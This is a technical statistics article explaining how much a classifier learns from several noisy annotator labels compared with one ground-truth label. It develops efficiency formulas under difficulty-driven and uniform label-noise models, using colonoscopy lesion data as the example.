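# Many noisy human labels or one ground-truth label: how much each teaches a classifier

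## Ground truth, noisy labels and how their value is measured

A classifier is a rule that assigns an example to a class based on its measured features. Statisticians usually build the rule from training examples that have already been labeled with a class, and in medicine those labels may come from a laboratory or a clinician. Mesejo, Pizarro and colleagues (2016), in *Computer-Aided Classification of Gastrointestinal Lesions in Regular Colonoscopy*, collected 76 colonoscopy videos of growths in the bowel and asked seven gastroenterologists (four experts and three beginners) to classify each growth from the video alone. Histology, the examination of tissue under a microscope, supplied the true class. One growth, H-10, was a hyperplastic polyp, a type that doctors can generally leave in place, but four of the seven clinicians classified it as one of two precancerous types. The public version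 of the data, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Gastrointestinal Lesions in Regular Colonoscopy* (2016), allows users to merge the two precancerous types into a "malignant" class and call the hyperplastic polyps "benign". With that grouping, H-10 has four votes for malignant, three for benign, and a tissue result of benign.

The patient needs the tissue result, but for someone training a classifier on such cases, the question is whether the one result or the seven opinions would be more useful. The tissue result is a ground-truth label, or gold label, meaning the correct class as established by a trusted source. Each opinion is a noisy label, one annotator's judgement, which may be wrong. A classifier has to learn how features relate to class across all patients, so a correct answer about one patient matters less than it may seem. Whether seven fallible answers are better depends mainly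 on why the clinicians err.

### The class probability

Much of the theory uses logistic regression, a standard model for two-class problems. It assumes that an example with features x belongs to the positive class with probability

τ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β′x)),

where β holds one coefficient for each feature plus an intercept, and β′x is the weighted sum of the features. Training means choosing the β that makes the observed labels most probable. The quantity τ(x) is the class probability, and the points at which it equals one half form the decision boundary.

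Suppose a single texture score describes each lesion. The scores follow a bell curve centred on −1 for benign lesions and on +1 for malignant ones, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the two classes are equally common. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of malignancy at score x is then exactly a logistic curve with intercept 0 and slope 2, τ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−2x)). A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of 0.42 gives 0.70, and a score of 2 gives 0.98. The best possible rule is to classify a lesion as malignant whenever its score is above zero. This rule misclassifies 15.9% of lesions because the bell curves overlap, and no amount of training data can lower this error rate.

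The true class is therefore itself random once the features are fixed. Of 100 lesions with a score of 0.42, about 70 will be malignant and 30 benign. This happens because the score leaves out relevant information, not because the tissue test is wrong. In the colonoscopy study, for example, neither the clinicians nor the computer had the lesion's location in the colon. Mesejo and colleagues point out that one precancerous type usually occurs on the right side and hyperplastic polyps mainly on the left.

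A gold label shows whether one lesion is malignant but leaves τ unknown, because it is a single draw that comes out malignant with probability τ. If one lesion has τ = 0.7 and another has τ = 0.95, the laboratory will, more often than not, report both as malignant, and those two results won't show that the first was a much closer call. Logistic regression gets around this by pooling the lesions. Every label helps estimate the same few coefficients, so the model can estimate the curve from many single draws at different scores.

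### Fisher information

Fisher information measures how precisely data pin down a model's parameters. For logistic regression the derivation is short. Write z for a gold label, 1 if the example is positive and 0 if it is negative. The log-likelihood of one example is zβ′x − log(1 + exp(β′x)), and its derivative with respect to β is (z − τ)x, the gap between the label and its expected value, multiplied by the features. The Fisher information is the variance of this derivative. Since z is a coin toss with success probability τ, its variance is τ(1 − τ), and the information per example comes to

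I = average over examples of τ(x)(1 − τ(x)) xx′.

Here x includes a constant 1 for the intercept, and xx′ is the matrix of products of its entries. When the number of examples n is large, the estimation error in β has a covariance matrix close to I⁻¹/n, the smallest large-sample variance available.

The factor τ(1 − τ) is 0.25 on the decision boundary, 0.21 at τ = 0.7, 0.09 at τ = 0.9 and about 0.01 at τ = 0.99. A lesion with τ = 0.99 will almost certainly test malignant, and that result barely changes the estimates. In the texture example, the 48% of lesions with scores between −1 and 1 provide about 81% of the information on the intercept.

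The slope, however, is best estimated from lesions at a moderate distance from the boundary, with scores of around 1.2 in either direction, because the factor xx′ gives extra weight to examples far from zero. This hardly matters for the error rate in the example. A small mistake in the slope makes the predicted probabilities too extreme or too close to one half but doesn't move the boundary, whereas a mistake in the intercept shifts the boundary and causes lesions to be misclassified.

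### Asymptotic relative efficiency

Precise coefficients matter only because they help lower the error rate. Any classifier trained on finite data has a higher error rate than the best possible rule, and the difference is its excess error. In 1975 the statistician Bradley Efron used excess error to compare logistic regression with linear discriminant analysis, an older method that models the features in each class as a bell curve. Lee and Wang, in *Does Modeling Lead to More Accurate Classification?*, define his measure, the asymptotic relative efficiency (ARE), as the ratio of the two methods' expected excess errors as the number of training examples grows without limit. Efron found that when the bell curves were correct, logistic regression was typically between one half and two thirds as effective as discriminant analysis, because it assumes less about the features.

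Ahfock and McLachlan (2021), in *Harmless label noise and informative soft-labels in supervised classification*, apply the same ratio to two kinds of label instead of two methods:

ARE = (excess error after training on gold labels) / (excess error after training on noisy labels).

Both classifiers train on the same n examples, and an ARE above 1 favours the noisy labels. An ARE of 3 means that the classifier trained on gold labels has three times the expected excess error of the one trained on noisy labels. Because expected excess error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, it would need about three times as many examples to match the other's excess error.

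With 100 gold-labelled lesions, the large-sample formula gives an excess error of about 0.27 percentage points in the texture example. Noisy labels with an ARE of 3 would reduce it to 0.09 points, which would take about 300 lesions with gold labels alone. The total error rate, however, would fall only from 16.1% to 16.0%, so a large ARE can be nearly invisible in a table of accuracies. The gap widens with the number of features. In this setting, each extra feature, even a useless one, adds 0.27 points to the gold-label excess error with 100 lesions, because its coefficient has to be estimated too.

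The ARE compares equal numbers of examples, though the number of labels and their cost may differ. Seven opinions on each of 76 lesions make 532 judgements, compared with 76 tissue results. Converting the ARE into sample sizes also assumes that both classifiers approach the best possible rule as data accumulate. If label errors move the boundary to the wrong place, the excess error of the classifier trained on noisy labels levels off above zero while the other's keeps falling, so the ARE is zero.

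### Two accounts of a noisy label

Whether that happens depends on how the noisy label comes about, and the literature contains two quite different accounts. On one, the annotator makes an independent reading of the same ambiguous features. On the other, the annotator's label is a corrupted copy of the true class. As chains:

- **Independent reading:** features → noisy label
- **Corrupted copy:** features → true class → noisy label

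In the independent-reading account, the true class and the annotator's label arise separately from the features, and the annotator knows nothing about the true class beyond what the features show. Ahfock and McLachlan model this by drawing the annotator's label from the class probabilities given the features. If a lesion has probability τ = 0.7 of being malignant, the clinician answers "malignant" with probability 0.7. The true class is an independent draw with the same probability, so the two disagree with probability 2τ(1 − τ). These errors are difficulty-driven noise because they are most common where the features leave the class uncertain.

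Uniform noise, the simplest model of label noise, flips every true label with the same probability ε, however easy the example. In class-conditional noise, the flip probability depends only on the true class. The table gives the chance that a label is wrong under each model, with ε set at 20%.

| Class probability τ | Independent reading | Corrupted copy, ε = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 20% |
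| 0.70 | 42% | 20% |
| 0.90 | 18% | 20% |
| 0.99 | 2% | 20% |

The error rate of an independent reading, 2τ(1 − τ), is twice the example's weight in the Fisher information. Errors caused by difficulty are therefore most common on the examples that matter most for training. These errors need not mislead the classifier, because it has to learn τ, and a label that is wrong about the lesion can still be a fair draw from τ.

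The same votes also mean different things under the two accounts. Suppose that five of seven clinicians call a lesion malignant. Under the corrupted-copy account, if each vote is a copy of the truth with a 20% flip rate, the flips are independent, and the two classes are equally common beforehand, the odds that the lesion is malignant are 64 to 1, and enough further votes could replace the biopsy. If each vote is instead an independent reading, the votes estimate τ at roughly 0.7, and the lesion may well be benign. More votes would make that estimate more precise but would never settle the class.

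Dawid and Skene's model is the best-known one that treats a noisy label as a corrupted copy of the true label. *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, a chapter in the guide to the statistical programming language Stan, describes it in two steps. The true class is drawn first, according to how common each class is, and then each annotator's label is drawn with probabilities that depend on that class. Each annotator has a separate table of these probabilities, called a confusion matrix, so the model can distinguish a clinician who over-calls malignancy from one who misses it. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) formulates the model so that, given an example's true label, its features don't affect an annotator's response and the annotators' errors are independent of one another.

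This last assumption is strong. The seven clinicians all misjudged another benign lesion, H-14. If they had erred independently, at the average rates Mesejo and colleagues report for experts and beginners on benign lesions, the chance of a unanimous mistake on at least one of the 21 benign lesions would have been about one in forty. Such a mistake is less surprising if H-14 looked malignant on video.

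### Where the two accounts came from

Statisticians first studied label errors by assuming that the mislabeled samples were a random selection from their class. Peter Lachenbruch examined how such errors in the training data affect discriminant analysis in 1966, and Geoffrey McLachlan derived large-sample results for the same problem in 1972. In 1974 Lachenbruch considered errors that depend on how far an observation lies from the class means. Efron's efficiency comparison, published in 1975, did not include label errors.

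Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate clinicians' error rates from patient records, where several clinicians may give conflicting answers and nobody knows the true one. The procedure starts from a rough guess at each patient's true class, computes every clinician's error rates as if the guess were right, uses those rates to revise the guess, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. It relies on the pattern of agreement, so a clinician who often disagrees with otherwise consistent colleagues gets a high estimated error rate.

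In *Linear Discriminant Analysis with Misallocation in Training Samples*, Chhikara and McKeon (1982) worked on a NASA crop survey in which analysts labelled fields from the same satellite data that the classifier would later use. They called purely random errors unrealistic in such a case and instead made errors more likely the further an observation lay from its own class towards the other. For two bell curves spaced as in the texture example, with two features and 100 training samples, they calculated an average error rate of 16.2% with correct labels. Mislabelling a fifth of one class raised it to 19.3% if the errors were random, but only to 17.7% if they were concentrated towards the other class. In both cases, some of the increase would remain even with unlimited data, because mislabelling only one class moves the boundary.

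Later work on groups of annotators mostly assumed that errors were equally likely for every item in a class. Ahfock and McLachlan (the same McLachlan as in the 1972 paper) found little statistical work that both modelled errors near the boundary and measured the information lost relative to gold labels. They did both by combining the independent reading with Efron's ratio.

Real annotators probably don't fully match either account. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) treat labelling as a measurement and split its error into the difficulty of the item, the stable tendencies of the annotator, and situational lapses, such as from fatigue. The first component resembles difficulty-driven noise, and they liken the second to the Dawid–Skene model. They found evidence of all three in a language data set where several annotators judged whether one sentence follows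 from another.

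## Theory: annotators who err only on hard cases

In the independent-reading account, an annotator picks each class with exactly its class probability. Ahfock and McLachlan begin by observing that this annotator's labels are as useful as gold labels for training, even though many of them are wrong. The features come from the same population whichever label accompanies them. Given features x, the true class is positive with probability τ(x), and so is the annotator's label. The pair (features, noisy label) therefore has the same joint distribution as the pair (features, true label), so a statistician given one data set of each kind could not tell which was which.

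The result is exact at every sample size and holds for any training method, because training uses only features and labels. It also applies to testing. If a hospital scores a finished classifier against fresh labels from the same annotator, the expected error rate is the same as with biopsies. The annotator's mistakes make some correct predictions look wrong and some wrong ones look correct, and the two effects cancel on average.

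With several classes, the annotator and the truth agree on class i with probability τᵢ², so the chance of a wrong label is

P(wrong label) = 1 − (τ₁² + τ₂² + … ).

A lesion with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for three classes gets a wrong label 62% of the time. For two classes the formula reduces to 2τ(1 − τ). Ahfock and McLachlan simulated 500 examples from two bell curves, spaced as in the texture example. The annotator mislabeled 24% of them, mostly close to the boundary (the long-run rate is 22.5%). A classifier trained on such labels has the same expected error rate as one trained on 500 correct labels.

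The harmless labels are not the most accurate ones available, since an annotator who always named the likelier class would be wrong only 15.9% of the time in this example. The model does not require annotators to randomize their answers deliberately. Suppose that a clinician perceives the log-odds of malignancy, log(τ/(1 − τ)), with a random error and names whichever class the perceived value favours. If the error follows a logistic distribution with scale 1, the clinician answers "malignant" with probability exactly τ. In the texture example, that means misjudging the score with a standard deviation of about 0.9, nearly the spread of the scores within a class. A clinician whose errors are typically smaller or larger than this does not fit the model, and the consequences appear below.

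### Several independent readings

Suppose m annotators of this kind label every example independently. The number of positive votes, S, is binomial with m trials and success probability τ. Logistic regression can use all the votes if each example is entered m times, once per vote. The log-likelihood of one example is then Sβ′x − m log(1 + exp(β′x)). Because the votes are independent given the features, their information adds up to m times the Fisher information of a gold label, and the ARE is m. Seven such clinicians labelling 76 lesions would provide as much information as biopsy labels for 532 lesions.

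Seven opinions can teach a classifier more than one laboratory result because they are seven draws from τ, while the laboratory result is only one. At τ = 0.7, one draw has a standard deviation of 0.46, and the average of seven has a standard deviation of 0.17. Repeating the laboratory test would not narrow this gap, because the lesion has only one true class and a second biopsy would return the same answer. Another ground-truth draw at the same features requires another patient.

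### When the annotators share a mistaken view

Few annotators can know τ exactly, and people with similar training are likely to misjudge a given lesion in the same direction. Ahfock and McLachlan allow for this with a Dirichlet-multinomial model. With two classes, the annotators all have the same probability p of calling a given example positive, and they vote independently. For each example, p is drawn from a beta distribution, which covers the interval from 0 to 1, with parameters α0τ and α0(1 − τ). On average p equals τ, but for any one example it may be too high or too low.

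The overdispersion parameter α0 sets how far p strays. Simas, Barreto-Souza and Rocha (2008), in *Improved estimators for a general class of beta regression models*, describe the beta distribution by its mean and a precision parameter, and α0 plays the part of the precision here. In their form, the variance of the group view is

Var(p) = τ(1 − τ) / (1 + α0).

For a lesion with τ = 0.7, the group view has a standard deviation of 0.05 if α0 is 100, 0.14 if it is 10, and 0.32 if it is 1. As α0 approaches zero, p approaches either 0 or 1, and the annotators vote unanimously.

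An urn produces the same pattern of votes, with α0 as the starting number of balls. With α0 = 10 and τ = 0.7, the urn starts with seven balls marked malignant and three marked benign. Each annotator draws a ball, votes accordingly, and returns it along with another of the same kind. The first annotator votes malignant with probability 0.70. After one malignant vote, the second annotator votes malignant with probability 8/11, or 0.73, and after four in a row, the fifth does so with probability 0.79. With α0 = 1, these probabilities for the second and fifth annotators rise to 0.85 and 0.94. Real annotators' votes can follow this pattern even if they don't see each other's answers, because they share the view p.

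The conditional correlation, ρ, measures the same tendency. It is the correlation between two annotators' votes once the features are fixed. Their covariance is the variance of p, and each vote has variance τ(1 − τ), so

ρ = 1 / (1 + α0).

An α0 of 10 means a correlation of 0.09, and an α0 of 1 means 0.5.

Raw agreement is a poor guide to ρ, because annotators also agree when a case is easy. In the texture example, two annotators with independent readings (ρ = 0) would agree on 77.5% of lesions, and with α0 = 10 they would agree on 79.6%. The rates differ by only about two percentage points, but adding annotators increases the group's value without limit when ρ = 0, while with α0 = 10 the value levels off at 11 gold labels per lesion, as the formula below shows.

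α0 does not measure accuracy either. One panel might see everything and always name the correct class, while the members of another all repeat a single random reading of the features. Both panels are always unanimous, their votes have the same distribution given the features, and α0 is at its limit of zero for both. Each panel's votes on a lesion are exactly as useful for training as one gold label, since every vote after the first is a repetition. A group may therefore have a low α0 because its members share a misconception, or because they know something relevant that the classifier's features leave out, such as the lesion's position in the colon.

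### The efficiency formula, step by step

Ahfock and McLachlan train ordinary logistic regression on the vote counts, as if the votes were independent. That likelihood is wrong when the annotators' votes are correlated, so they have to establish whether the estimate still converges to the right answer and how precise it is.

The score, which is the derivative of one example's log-likelihood with respect to β, is (S − mτ)x. Each annotator votes positive with probability τ on average, whatever the value of α0, so S has expected value mτ and the score averages zero at the true β. This is enough for the estimate to be consistent, meaning that it converges to the true coefficients as examples accumulate. The same principle applies to quasi-likelihood methods in general, which specify the mean and variance of the data without a full distribution. *Empirical bias-reducing adjustments to estimating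 functions* (2020) states the condition that the assumed relationship between the mean and the coefficients must be correct.

**The variance of the votes.** S varies for two reasons. With p fixed, the votes are binomial with variance mp(1 − p), which averages mτ(1 − τ) · α0/(1 + α0). The group view itself also varies, and this adds m² · τ(1 − τ)/(1 + α0). The sum is

Var(S) = mτ(1 − τ) · (m + α0)/(1 + α0).

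If the votes were independent, their sum would have variance mτ(1 − τ). The shared view multiplies this variance by (m + α0)/(1 + α0), which is 15/11, or about 1.36, for five annotators and α0 = 10.

**The sandwich formula.** When a likelihood is correct, its average curvature equals the variance of its score, and the inverse of either gives the large-sample variance of the estimate. Here the two differ. With I again standing for the Fisher information of a gold label, the curvature is H = mI, as it would be for independent votes, but the variance of the score is G = mI · (m + α0)/(1 + α0). The estimate then has variance H⁻¹GH⁻¹/n, which statisticians call the sandwich formula because G sits between two copies of H⁻¹. Inverting the sandwich gives the Godambe information, the counterpart of Fisher information for a likelihood that may be wrong:

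HG⁻¹H = m(1 + α0)/(m + α0) · I.

**The excess error.** With many examples, expected excess error is proportional to the variance of the coefficients, weighted by how sharply the error rate rises as each coefficient moves away from its true value. The weights are the same for both kinds of label, and the two variances differ only by a constant factor. Everything about the features cancels, which leaves

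ARE = m(1 + α0) / (m + α0).

The result does not depend on the number of features or on how far apart the classes lie. With five annotators and α0 = 10, the ARE is 5 × 11/15 ≈ 3.67. As the number of annotators m grows, the ARE approaches 1 + α0.

| Annotators per example, m | α0 = 1 | α0 = 10 | α0 = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.83 | 1.98 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 3.67 | 4.81 |
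| 10 | 1.82 | 5.50 | 9.18 |
| 50 | 1.96 | 9.17 | 33.67 |
| No limit | 2.00 | 11.00 | 101.00 |

A group of α0 annotators reaches half the maximum value, which gives a rough rule for when to stop recruiting. With α0 = 10, the second annotator adds 0.83 of a gold label per example, the eleventh adds 0.26, and the fifty-first adds 0.03. Ahfock and McLachlan's simulations with 500 examples gave similar values.

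Ordinary logistic regression software prints standard errors that are too small for this method, because it treats every vote as independent. With 50 annotators and α0 = 10, the true variance is 5.5 times the printed one, so the standard errors should be 2.3 times as large. The formula also assumes that every example has the same number of votes. When the numbers differ, ordinary logistic regression gives a lesion with 50 votes 50 times the weight of a lesion with one, though at α0 = 10 it carries only nine times the information.

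### An effective sample size

Survey statisticians have long used an equivalent formula. Substituting ρ = 1/(1 + α0) turns the ARE into

ARE = m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

The denominator is the design effect, which Leslie Kish defined in 1965 to measure how much precision a survey loses by sampling people in clusters. Ten interviews in one household reveal less about a country than interviews with ten strangers, because relatives resemble each other. Dividing the number of interviews by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of unrelated people who would provide the same precision. In labelling, each example corresponds to a household, and the votes on it to the household's members.

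The formula applies wherever measurements come in groups. *Hierarchical statistical techniques are necessary to draw reliable conclusions*, a paper on experiments with heart cells, gives an example with ten animals, 20 cells from each, and a correlation of 0.5 between cells from the same animal. The 200 cells have an effective sample size of about 19. By the same arithmetic, 20 opinions on each lesion with ρ = 0.5 are equivalent to 1.9 gold labels per lesion. The same problem arises in trials that randomise whole seminar groups of students. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most correlations in such trials lie between 0 and 0.20, although the range is very wide. A correlation of 0.20 would correspond to an α0 of 4 and cap the ARE at 5. Ahfock and McLachlan estimated an α0 of a little over 5 for the colonoscopy clinicians, which would correspond to a correlation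 of about 0.16, also between 0 and 0.20.

Labelling differs from these cases because votes have to be converted to gold labels. A survey's effective sample size is a number of interviews, and each interview is a direct observation of the thing under study. The ARE is measured in gold labels, and the conversion works only because a single vote is worth exactly one gold label when its average is τ. If each vote were worth less, the design effect would still describe how much the votes overlap, but the result would be in units worth less than a gold label.

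### The floor

In the model, the ARE stays at 1 or above however small α0 becomes, so noisy labels are never less informative than gold ones. Ahfock and McLachlan list this as a limitation because the model cannot reproduce cases from earlier experiments where several noisy labels were less informative than one gold label.

The floor on the ARE comes from the assumption that votes average τ at every point, not from the beta distribution. Under that assumption, the variance of S is largest when all m annotators give identical answers, in which case it equals m²τ(1 − τ) and the ARE is 1. Correlation can therefore make every vote after the first uninformative, but it cannot reduce the information the first vote provides.

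The results change when the average vote departs from τ, even if the annotators still err mainly on hard cases and favour neither class. Ahfock and McLachlan do not consider this variation, but it is easy to calculate for the texture example. Suppose a clinician responds too weakly to the features, so that the log-odds of a malignant vote are half the true log-odds. This clinician calls a lesion at τ = 0.9 malignant 75% of the time. The votes still split evenly at the true boundary, so a classifier trained on them eventually finds the right boundary, but the labels near it are noisier. One such label per lesion has an ARE of 0.40, and it takes three independent clinicians of this kind to outperform a biopsy.

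A more consistent clinician, whose log-odds are double the true ones, says "malignant" 99% of the time at τ = 0.9. One label per lesion from this clinician has an ARE of about 2.1, so a single opinion is worth more than the true class for finding the boundary. This is because the opinion depends more reliably on the features than the true class does. However, the classifier loses calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, because it learns the clinician's probabilities instead of the patients'. It reports a 99% chance of malignancy for lesions that are malignant 90% of the time.

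The value of 1 therefore results from annotators having exactly the right amount of noise. It's a convenient reference point, but opinions may not match biopsies even when difficulty causes the errors.

### The ceiling

The limit of 1 + α0 bounds only what ordinary logistic regression gains from the votes, although Ahfock and McLachlan describe α0 as an upper bound on what imperfect labels can add. Logistic regression treats the votes as independent and so uses the wrong likelihood. A method with the correct likelihood for overdispersed votes can extract more information from them.

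The size of the gap is easiest to find with an unlimited number of annotators, a calculation that does not appear in Ahfock and McLachlan's paper. The share of positive votes then reveals the group view p exactly, and each example supplies one draw from a beta distribution with mean τ. Take α0 = 1 and a lesion on the boundary, with τ = 0.5. Three quantities measure how much this example contributes about τ:

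- A gold label has information 1/(τ(1 − τ)) = **4**.
- Ordinary logistic regression on the votes has information (1 + α0)/(τ(1 − τ)) = **8**, the inverse of the variance of p.
- The full beta likelihood has information α0²[ψ′(α0τ) + ψ′(α0(1 − τ))] = π², or about **9.87**.

The last expression comes from the Fisher information that Simas and colleagues derive for beta regression. Here ψ′ is the trigamma function, the second derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function, and ψ′(½) is π²/2. So at this point the votes are worth 2.47 gold labels, more than the supposed ceiling of 2. The extra information arises because the beta likelihood uses the log-odds of p, while logistic regression uses p itself.

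With realistic panels, the advantage on the boundary nearly disappears. The table shows the same calculation for one annotator and for five, and adds a lesion with τ = 0.9. All figures are calculated with α0 = 1 taken as known.

| Annotators | Logistic regression, τ = 0.5 | Full likelihood, τ = 0.5 | Logistic regression, τ = 0.9 | Full likelihood, τ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
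| 5 | 6.7 | 6.8 | 18.5 | 22.8 |
| No limit | 8.0 | 9.9 | 22.2 | 103.4 |

Five annotators yield only 2% more information under the full likelihood at τ = 0.5, but 23% more at τ = 0.9. This fits earlier work by the statistician David Firth, which *Local mixture models of exponential families* (2007) cites as showing that quasi-likelihood performs poorly when the data are strongly skewed. Votes on a lesion with τ = 0.9 are skewed, with most panels unanimous and a few split or unanimous the other way.

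The figure of 103.4 does not justify hiring a larger panel. Among lesions with τ = 0.9, a beta distribution with α0 = 1 gives a quarter of them a chance of a benign vote of about one in a million or lower. The extra information comes from distinguishing one in a million from one in a thousand, and a panel would need millions of members to show the difference. It also depends on the beta curve being exactly right at those extremes, and there is no reason to believe it is. Ahfock and McLachlan acknowledge that they use the curve because it makes the mathematics tractable.

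Ordinary logistic regression converges on the true coefficients as long as the votes average τ, whatever the distribution of the group view, whereas the full likelihood can converge on the wrong ones if that distribution isn't a beta. So for a panel of five or ten, 1 + α0 is a sensible ceiling to plan with, even though the labels themselves don't impose it.

### The assumptions

Ahfock and McLachlan assume that the annotators have comparable skill and that none of them mislabels on purpose. They expect this to fail on crowdsourcing platforms that anyone can join, and consider it more plausible for qualified experts in a medical study. Unequal skill becomes a problem when it shifts the annotators' average vote. If one clinician over-calls malignancy and another under-calls it by the same amount at every value of x, the expected vote count is still mτ and the estimate remains consistent.

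They also assume that the group's errors on different examples are independent. The model can treat H-14, the benign lesion that all seven clinicians misjudged, as one unlucky draw of p, but it can't account for a group that misjudges every lesion resembling H-14. Ahfock and McLachlan think such correlation is plausible and suggest allowing the random views of similar examples to be correlated, though they expect this to make the efficiency formula harder to derive. If errors are correlated only within small batches of lesions, the estimate is less precise but still converges. If the group consistently misjudges a type of lesion, adding more examples doesn't correct the error.

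The formula does not allow for that last case, shared bias. Suppose every clinician leans towards malignancy, perhaps because missing a cancer is worse than a needless operation, and this raises the log-odds of a malignant label by 0.5 for every lesion. Each clinician then calls a fifty-fifty lesion malignant 62% of the time. In the texture example, the classifier learns a boundary at −0.25 instead of 0, and its error rate settles at 16.6%. The excess error of 0.75 percentage points is nearly three times that of a classifier trained on just 100 biopsies, and adding more clinicians or lesions does not remove it. The conditional correlation does not reveal the bias, because clinicians who share the same shifted probability can still vote independently.

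The practical effect of miscalibration depends on its form. *Learning with Confidence* tested classifiers trained on soft labels, which give a probability for each class instead of a single answer, and included four kinds of miscalibration known to affect human annotators. Methods using soft labels still outperformed methods using one hard label per example. This is an encouraging result for keeping annotators' uncertainty, but it doesn't show how much worse either kind of label would be than a biopsy result. Under the shift in the clinicians' log-odds, a soft label would be biased towards malignancy just as the votes are.

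## Theory: errors that strike easy and hard cases alike

Some labelling errors have nothing to do with how a case looks. A tired clinician presses the wrong key, or a clerk copies a result into the wrong row, and these errors affect obvious cancers as often as borderline ones. Uniform noise describes them with a single probability ε of flipping the label, the same for every case.

A noisy label can then be positive in two ways. Either the lesion is malignant and its label survives, or the lesion is benign and its label flips. The probability of a positive label is therefore

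q = (1 − ε)τ + ε(1 − τ) = ε + (1 − 2ε)τ.

With ε at 20%, q runs from 0.2 for lesions that are certainly benign to 0.8 for lesions that are certainly malignant. A logistic curve runs from 0 to 1, so no choice of coefficients lets ordinary logistic regression match q. (The figures for the texture example in this section come from applying the formulas to it directly. None of them appears in the papers cited.)

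### Fitting the wrong curve

Noise weakens the apparent effect of the features. Since q changes by only 1 − 2ε for each unit change in τ, a feature's effect on the noisy label is 60% of its effect on the true class when ε is 20%. According to *Misclassification in Binary Choice Models*, Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton showed in 1998 that when errors are unrelated to the features, these effects shrink in proportion to the sum of the two misclassification probabilities.

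The coefficients of an uncorrected fit shrink further than that. In the texture example the true slope is 2, but logistic regression on labels with 20% uniform noise converges to a slope of about 0.71. The extra shrinkage comes from the obvious cases, because a fifth of the lesions that look plainly malignant are labeled benign, which flattens the fitted curve. The fitted model gives a lesion with a 95% chance of malignancy a predicted probability of 74%.

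The noise leaves the best decision boundary unchanged, because q equals one half exactly when τ does. The best rule for predicting noisy labels is therefore also the best rule for predicting the true class. In the texture example, the uncorrected fit finds this boundary because the classes are equally common and the features are symmetric around it.

Symmetry matters separately for the boundary's direction and its position. Li and Duan (1989), in *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation*, studied regressions that use the wrong curve to connect features and outcome. If the features are elliptically symmetric, as in a single multivariate bell curve, the fitted slopes are still correct up to a common multiplier. The same holds for two bell curves with equal spreads, so the boundary is parallel to the true one.

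A parallel boundary can still be in the wrong place. In *Classification with imperfect training labels*, Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018) simulated bell curves spaced as in the texture example, but with nine observations from one class for every one from the other, and flipped 30% of the labels. The best possible rule misclassifies 7.0% of observations. By their formula, the error of linear discriminant analysis under this noise approaches 8.6% as the training set grows, and uncorrected logistic regression settles at nearly the same figure. Always predicting the more common class would give an error of 10%, so the noise removes about half of the improvement the features could provide, and more data would not recover it.

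Discriminant analysis normally fails in this way. Cannings and colleagues prove that when the classes are unequal in size, the method finds the right boundary at only one spacing of the classes for each noise rate. Lachenbruch's 1966 finding that uniform errors do no lasting harm holds for classes of equal size.

### Errors that favour one class

Class-conditional noise flips the labels of benign lesions with probability ε₀ and those of malignant lesions with probability ε₁. The noisy label is then positive with probability ε₀ + (1 − ε₀ − ε₁)τ, which generally crosses one half somewhere other than the true boundary.

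Suppose a clinic records 30% of benign lesions as malignant and 10% of malignant ones as benign. In the texture example, the labels' average error rate is still 20%, but the noisy labels now split evenly at a score of −0.35, where τ is one third. A flexible method that learns the noisy probabilities perfectly would put the boundary there and misclassify 17.3% of lesions, against 15.9% for the best rule. Ordinary logistic regression does much worse because the noisy probabilities don't follow a logistic curve. Its boundary ends up at about −0.67, and its error rate settles at 20.9%.

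Statisticians compared logistic regression with discriminant analysis under such errors long before crowdsourcing. Michalek and Tripathi (1980), in *The effect of errors in diagnosis and measurement*, found that as misclassification increases, both methods typically become more asymptotically biased and less efficient. Logistic regression compared better with discriminant analysis when the data contained errors, so errors reduce the advantage that Efron had found for discriminant analysis. Bi and Jeske (2010), in *The efficiency of logistic regression compared to normal discriminant analysis*, found a similar pattern for class-conditional noise. Low noise barely affected the limiting error rate of either method. Logistic regression did deteriorate, but less than discriminant analysis, particularly when the classes were close together.

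Cannings and colleagues give a general condition for the ideal boundary to survive, which also covers flip probabilities that vary with the features. At every point off the boundary, ε₀ and ε₁ must sum to less than one, and

(ε₁ − ε₀) / [(2τ − 1)(1 − ε₀ − ε₁)] < 1.

Near the boundary, 2τ − 1 is close to zero, so even a small fixed difference between the two flip probabilities violates the condition on one side of the boundary. If the two probabilities are equal at each point, the left-hand side is zero and the boundary does not move, even when some kinds of lesion are mislabeled far more often than others.

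The k-nearest-neighbour classifier, which takes a vote among the most similar training examples, finds the boundary because it assumes no particular curve. The version of the support vector machine that Cannings and colleagues analyse, which can bend its boundary to fit the data, also finds it. For nearest neighbours with at least five features, they show that uniform noise at rate ε multiplies the leading variance term by 1/(1 − 2ε)². At ε = 20% the factor is 2.78, and with the number of neighbours chosen optimally, the classifier needs 2.78 times as many examples to compensate.

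Their analysis also identifies label errors that help. Let g(τ) be the probability of mislabelling a benign lesion whose probability of being malignant, given its appearance, is τ, and let g(1 − τ) be the corresponding probability for a malignant lesion. The noise improves the nearest-neighbour classifier if the slope of g at the decision boundary is more than twice its value there. This requires the chance of labelling a benign lesion malignant to rise steeply as the lesion looks more malignant, which moves the labels closer to those of the best rule. Uniform noise cannot meet this condition because g is flat. For an independent reading, g(τ) = τ, and the slope is exactly twice the value. This agrees with the finding that such labels are worth as much as gold ones, although the theorem's conditions narrowly exclude this case.

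### How much can any method achieve?

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, bound what any method can guarantee when label flips depend on the features in unknown ways. Their bound uses the relative signal strength at each point, which with two classes is (q − ½)/(τ − ½) if q and τ fall on the same side of one half, and zero otherwise. Uniform noise at 20% gives a strength of 0.6 everywhere. In the clinic that over-records malignancy, the strength is zero for the 8% of lesions between the true boundary and the noisy one.

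Their lower bound on the worst-case excess error has two parts. With two classes, the first is half the share of examples whose signal is too weak, and more data does not reduce it. The second shrinks as examples accumulate but is larger when the signal in the remaining examples is weaker. A learner that ignores the noise and picks the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the given labels comes close to this bound, so no method can guarantee a much lower error without further knowledge.

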